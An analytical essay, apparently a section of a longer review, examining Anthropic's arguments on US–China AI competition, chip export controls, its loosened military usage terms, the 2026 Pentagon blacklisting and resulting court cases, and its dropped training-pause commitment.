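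Anthropic has some evidence that it matters which country leads in AI. In its May paper, it reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But these findings reflect the labs' current practices, and a Chinese lab could adopt better safeguards without any change in who leads.

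*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, rejected the division of countries into good democracies and bad autocracies. It accused Amodei of explaining how terrible the power of AI could be and then working to hand it to the world's most lethal military. It pointed out that the president in charge of that military had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. It argued that nations should work through international institutions instead of seeing themselves as locked in competition.

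Amodei had partly anticipated this criticism by ranking democracies as the second-greatest danger and proposing limits on them. He also says his concern is with a form of government, not the Chinese people. But his limits mainly protect a democracy's own citizens from their government. They do much less for people in a country that the democracy attacks, which was a large part of the magazine's complaint. The magazine's argument would be even more persuasive if it explained how international institutions could restrain a Chinese government unwilling to cooperate.

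404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* argued that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one were not the only choices, though its writer would choose the American one. The two worlds Amodei described in 2025 do leave out a negotiated balance. But he told ChinaTalk that the world would eventually need some kind of international governance, and that he hoped the United States would lead it.

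Jacobin says Anthropic has a commercial interest in a new cold war, and it does. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and in *2028* the company also recommends promoting American AI abroad and helping US labs stop others from copying their models. But Anthropic gave up revenue from Chinese-linked firms, and Amodei has asked for binding rules on his own company. The commercial motive is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims against other people's evidence, but it doesn't mean a Chinese lead would be harmless.

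### The evidence on chips

The gap in computing power is large. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but the causes apply more widely. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. China's abundant energy does not make up for that. Anthropic cited an analysis of the two companies' plans that projected Huawei would produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

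The gap in models is much smaller. In May Anthropic said the best US systems were at least several months ahead, and in November Amodei wrote that US companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This raises the question of why the lead is so short if chips are so decisive.

Anthropic blames loopholes. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. Chinese companies also reportedly train models in Southeast Asian data centers, which the controls do not prevent because US law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Some labs also carry out what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, in which they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

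Amodei's 2025 argument has a weakness, because a company that can rent a million chips abroad does not have to smuggle them. He told ChinaTalk at the time that remote access worried him less because the United States could cut it off instantly, though he thought such access would eventually have to end. The lead may also be short because talented researchers find ways to do more with fewer chips. Anthropic answers that finding those methods also takes a lot of computing power, so the side with more chips should still gain over time.

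The controls have probably slowed Chinese labs down, since some of their executives name chip shortages as a chief constraint. So far, though, the United States leads by months. In 2025 Amodei thought two years was the largest possible gap and the one to aim for. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic describes is still a forecast of what tighter controls could achieve.

### Export controls on Anthropic's own models

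In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department required the company to suspend foreign users' access to them on 12 June, the day after Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, as Lawfare (2026) recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

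In that essay, Amodei had asked for a law letting the government block dangerous models after outside testers had assessed them. The law would limit this power to four kinds of risk and guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department used a similar power without waiting for such a law. Its order also covered foreign users in general, including people in the democracies with which Amodei wants to share technology.

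The administration and Anthropic seem to have drawn different lessons. The administration acted as if its existing powers and informal requests were enough. It also got OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, while its June executive order on early access to new models disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic kept asking for legislation, and Amodei's next essay on the subject, in November, proposed principles for it. The episode shows that a company can help a democratic government get ahead in AI without gaining much say over how that government uses its power.

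### The training delay

That November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and the security around its weights (the files that contain the trained model). He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.

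A company that wants democracies to stay ahead can do this without contradicting itself. Amodei had said since early 2025 that the point of a lead was to use some of it for safety. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months, similar to the six months out of two years in his original example. The United States probably gives up less of its lead than that, because OpenAI and Google did not have to stop, so Anthropic mainly risks its position against American rivals. Better security also protects the lead, since a foreign government that stole the weights could close much of the gap at once.

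It is less clear whether the lead is long enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the group's Eli Lifland argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China could cover. Lifland wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate an international deal, and resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that companies can build AI safely. They disagree largely about how long it will take to learn to control very powerful AI. A modest lead might be enough if it takes a year or less, but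 if it takes closer to ten, chip controls can at most provide time to reach an agreement with China.

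## Military use, Anthropic's limits and the charge of mission drift

Amodei holds that democracies may use AI for defense so long as it does not make them resemble their adversaries. Anthropic applies that principle through its usage policy, which it has loosened considerably for defense customers since 2024. Critics see this as mission drift. In February 2026, however, the company refused to loosen the terms further, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

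### How the terms changed

Anthropic's June 2024 exceptions let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and left its other bans in force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's contractors also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. In the talks over GenAI.mil, Anthropic then agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions.

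| Use | Terms in 2024 | Anthropic's position by February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intelligence | Analysis allowed | Analysis and some collection allowed |
| Cyber operations | "Malicious" operations banned | Offensive operations allowed |
| Weapons | Design and use banned | Refused only fully autonomous weapons |
| Surveillance at home | Banned | Refused only mass surveillance of Americans |
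| Disinformation and censorship | Banned | Not among the limits it insisted on |

The change on cyber operations may be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic might never have considered lawful government hacking "malicious". The change on weapons is large. The 2024 terms barred agencies from using Claude to design any weapon, but by February 2026 the only weapons Anthropic still objected to were those that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

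Even Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was provisional. Amodei wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were too unreliable to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

He treated mass surveillance of Americans as wrong in itself, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life.

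The Pentagon's terms had always ruled out both uses, so the two red lines were what remained of a longer list of restrictions rather than new demands.

### The argument on LessWrong

Some people in the AI safety community predicted this loosening in November 2024, when Anthropic announced its deal with Palantir. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal on LessWrong. He said he had shown the company his post before publishing it, but that the views were his own. He argued that anyone worried about catastrophic risks from AI has to engage with the US government, and that trying to keep the government from using AI was not a viable strategy. He also warned against "Everything-Bagel AI Safety", by which he meant expecting a safety effort to prevent every possible government misuse as well as catastrophe.

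A frequent critic of Anthropic mostly agreed with him but worried that defense work might cloud the company's judgment and make it harder to hold to account. Another commenter thought the realistic alternative was for the National Security Agency to build its own models.

Two of the objections have held up well. One commenter wrote that usage policies are not commitments, and that Anthropic would probably allow weapons development if it became profitable enough. Another pointed out that Anthropic could not check what happened on classified systems, and that Edward Snowden's leaks had shown intelligence agencies breaking the rules against spying on Americans. He suggested letting a few Anthropic employees inspect how agencies used the models.

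A second Anthropic employee replied that the June 2024 terms still applied and were public. The reply was fair about the terms in 2024, but it could not bind the company later. The commenter's prediction about weapons was largely right, since Anthropic later offered to give up its general ban. But the commenter's claim that profit was the motive does not fit the refusal that followed.

### The Maduro raid and the Pentagon's demand

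US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Officials monitoring the operation had Claude on their screens, according to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. At a routine meeting soon afterwards, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive. The executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved and reported this to the Pentagon.

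Anthropic denied objecting, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no problem with the use. The government's evidence in court did not show whether the official was asking about the ethics of the raid or about Claude's ability to do the job. It also did not show that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Claude's role in the operation is not publicly known.

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the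 government.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Claude both as a security risk and as essential to national security. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI said that night that it had reached its own agreement for classified work. Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

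On 2 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, signed a memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Hegseth made the supply chain risk designation formal on 3 March, under two laws, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

By then the United States was at war with Iran. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that humans made the final decisions. The military did not name Claude in that statement, but other press reports said Claude was used in the campaign. The BBC reported in October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Futurism had raised concerns about Maven in 2024, when no public information connected Claude to it.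 Those concerns now look better founded.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under one of them must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law at issue, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with it. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had not given it a hearing before acting. She rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the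 Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. In the order, summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against interfering in how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1.

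The law in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this requires no bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

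Anthropic argued that it had no way to switch off a model already in service. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage". She concluded that manipulating requires deception, whereas Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly.

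The courts applied different laws, which accounts for much of their disagreement, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law in her case. But the courts do conflict on free speech. The majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason, and she had direct evidence in Michael's memorandum, which said the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The refusal adequately explains why the Pentagon would want a different supplier, but it is a much weaker explanation for Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. That attempt was part of the California case but not the Washington one.

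On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

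The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that day that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

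### Whom the red lines protect

Critics of military AI object that even if Anthropic had won everything it asked for, the Pentagon could still have used Claude to spy on foreigners and to help choose targets, as long as a person approved each strike. When someone posted Amodei's refusal on the Effective Altruism Forum, one non-American reader asked whether Anthropic thought mass surveillance of everyone else was fine.

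The question is hard to answer using Amodei's own argument. He wanted a limit on domestic surveillance partly because the law had not caught up with AI. US law gives foreigners abroad even less protection from American surveillance, so that reasoning should apply to them at least as strongly. Anthropic could reply that democracies need foreign intelligence to defend themselves, and Amodei says he supports lawful foreign intelligence. But that reply supports targeted spying and does not obviously justify watching whole populations.

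Amodei's answer about a school in Minab, Iran, showed the limits of the other red line. Amnesty International concluded that an unlawful US strike on the school killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that any such use would not have crossed the company's red lines.

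No public evidence establishes that Claude had any role at Minab, so citing the strike as a case of Claude killing civilians is unjustified. Amodei's answer still matters because his company could not find out whether its product was involved in one of the worst reported incidents of the war, and its rules would have allowed that use. A human who approves a bad target can kill as many people as an autonomous weapon that picks one. Requiring a human decision keeps someone responsible and gives them a chance to notice a mistake, but a hurried officer may approve what the software suggests without checking it.

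### Whether a company may refuse the military

The Pentagon makes almost the opposite objection. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked who should decide which uses are acceptable if not an elected Congress and president. Amodei is unelected and does not answer to the public. Thompson shared some of the worry about surveillance but thought the remedy was new laws and stronger oversight.

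Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, added that terms such as "autonomous" and "defensive" are hard to define in practice. A supplier that insists on them may end up arguing with its customer about their meaning in the middle of a war. Michael gave the court an example, saying Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had good reason to dislike the arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

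Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the Pentagon's case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military when it keeps control over lawful uses.

This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy from another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed. A company that refuses to sell a product for certain purposes does not overrule anyone if the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI signed within hours of the deadline. The charge that Anthropic was exercising a veto would be much stronger if it were the only source of something the military needed.

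Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson also argued that if AI becomes as powerful as that comparison implies, a company that controls it is building a rival to the state, which no government will tolerate. In his view, Anthropic would have to accept a subordinate position, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

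Thompson's argument is plausible as a prediction about governments, and it follows from Amodei's own view of where AI is heading. It is less persuasive as a defense of what the Pentagon did. Thompson said explicitly that his argument was about power and did not depend on democratic principle, and he conceded that current models do not yet rival the military. Amodei's fears also include a government powerful enough to compel an AI company to serve any lawful purpose, since the same government can influence what is lawful.

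The D.C. Circuit's docket lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, from Thayer, supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included former service secretaries, civil liberties organizations, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of them were defending limits on executive power more than Anthropic's red lines.

### Whether the mission held

Anthropic's supporters see the refusal as proof that the company kept to its principles in its dealings with the military. The company told the California court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the blacklisting.

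The refusal cost Anthropic money, though Lin's injunction prevented much of the loss, and the government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen. Hegseth had made his threat to Amodei in person two days earlier, so the company knew the risk when it refused. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep some of its limits, but weaker evidence that its mission has not changed, because the company had already offered to abandon most of the limits it had in 2024.

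Anthropic would probably dispute that looser terms amount to drift. Amodei had argued since October 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain military superiority, and a supplier with that aim would likely permit more military uses as its models improved. On this view, the 2024 terms were a cautious start. But Anthropic did not present them that way at the time, and someone who joined or trusted the company because of its ban on weapons work would have reason to feel misled.

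Another change in the same weeks may be better evidence of drift. In late February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities in its models. It dropped a promise, in place since 2023, to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if one careful developer paused while others kept going.

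Despite the timing, there is no good evidence that the Pentagon caused Anthropic to drop the pause from its scaling policy. Hegseth wanted control over how the military could use Claude. The scaling policy concerns when Anthropic may train its next model, so dropping the pause gave him nothing he had asked for. Lin's detailed account of the negotiations does not mention the change. Competition between AI companies explains it better, and is close to the reason Anthropic gave.

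That explanation is not especially reassuring. The promise to pause was closer to Anthropic's founding purpose than any of its rules for military customers, and the company gave it up when no government was threatening to ruin the company. The delay to pretraining that Amodei announced in November shows that Anthropic will still slow down when it thinks it should, but the old promise would have required it to stop even when its leaders wanted to continue.
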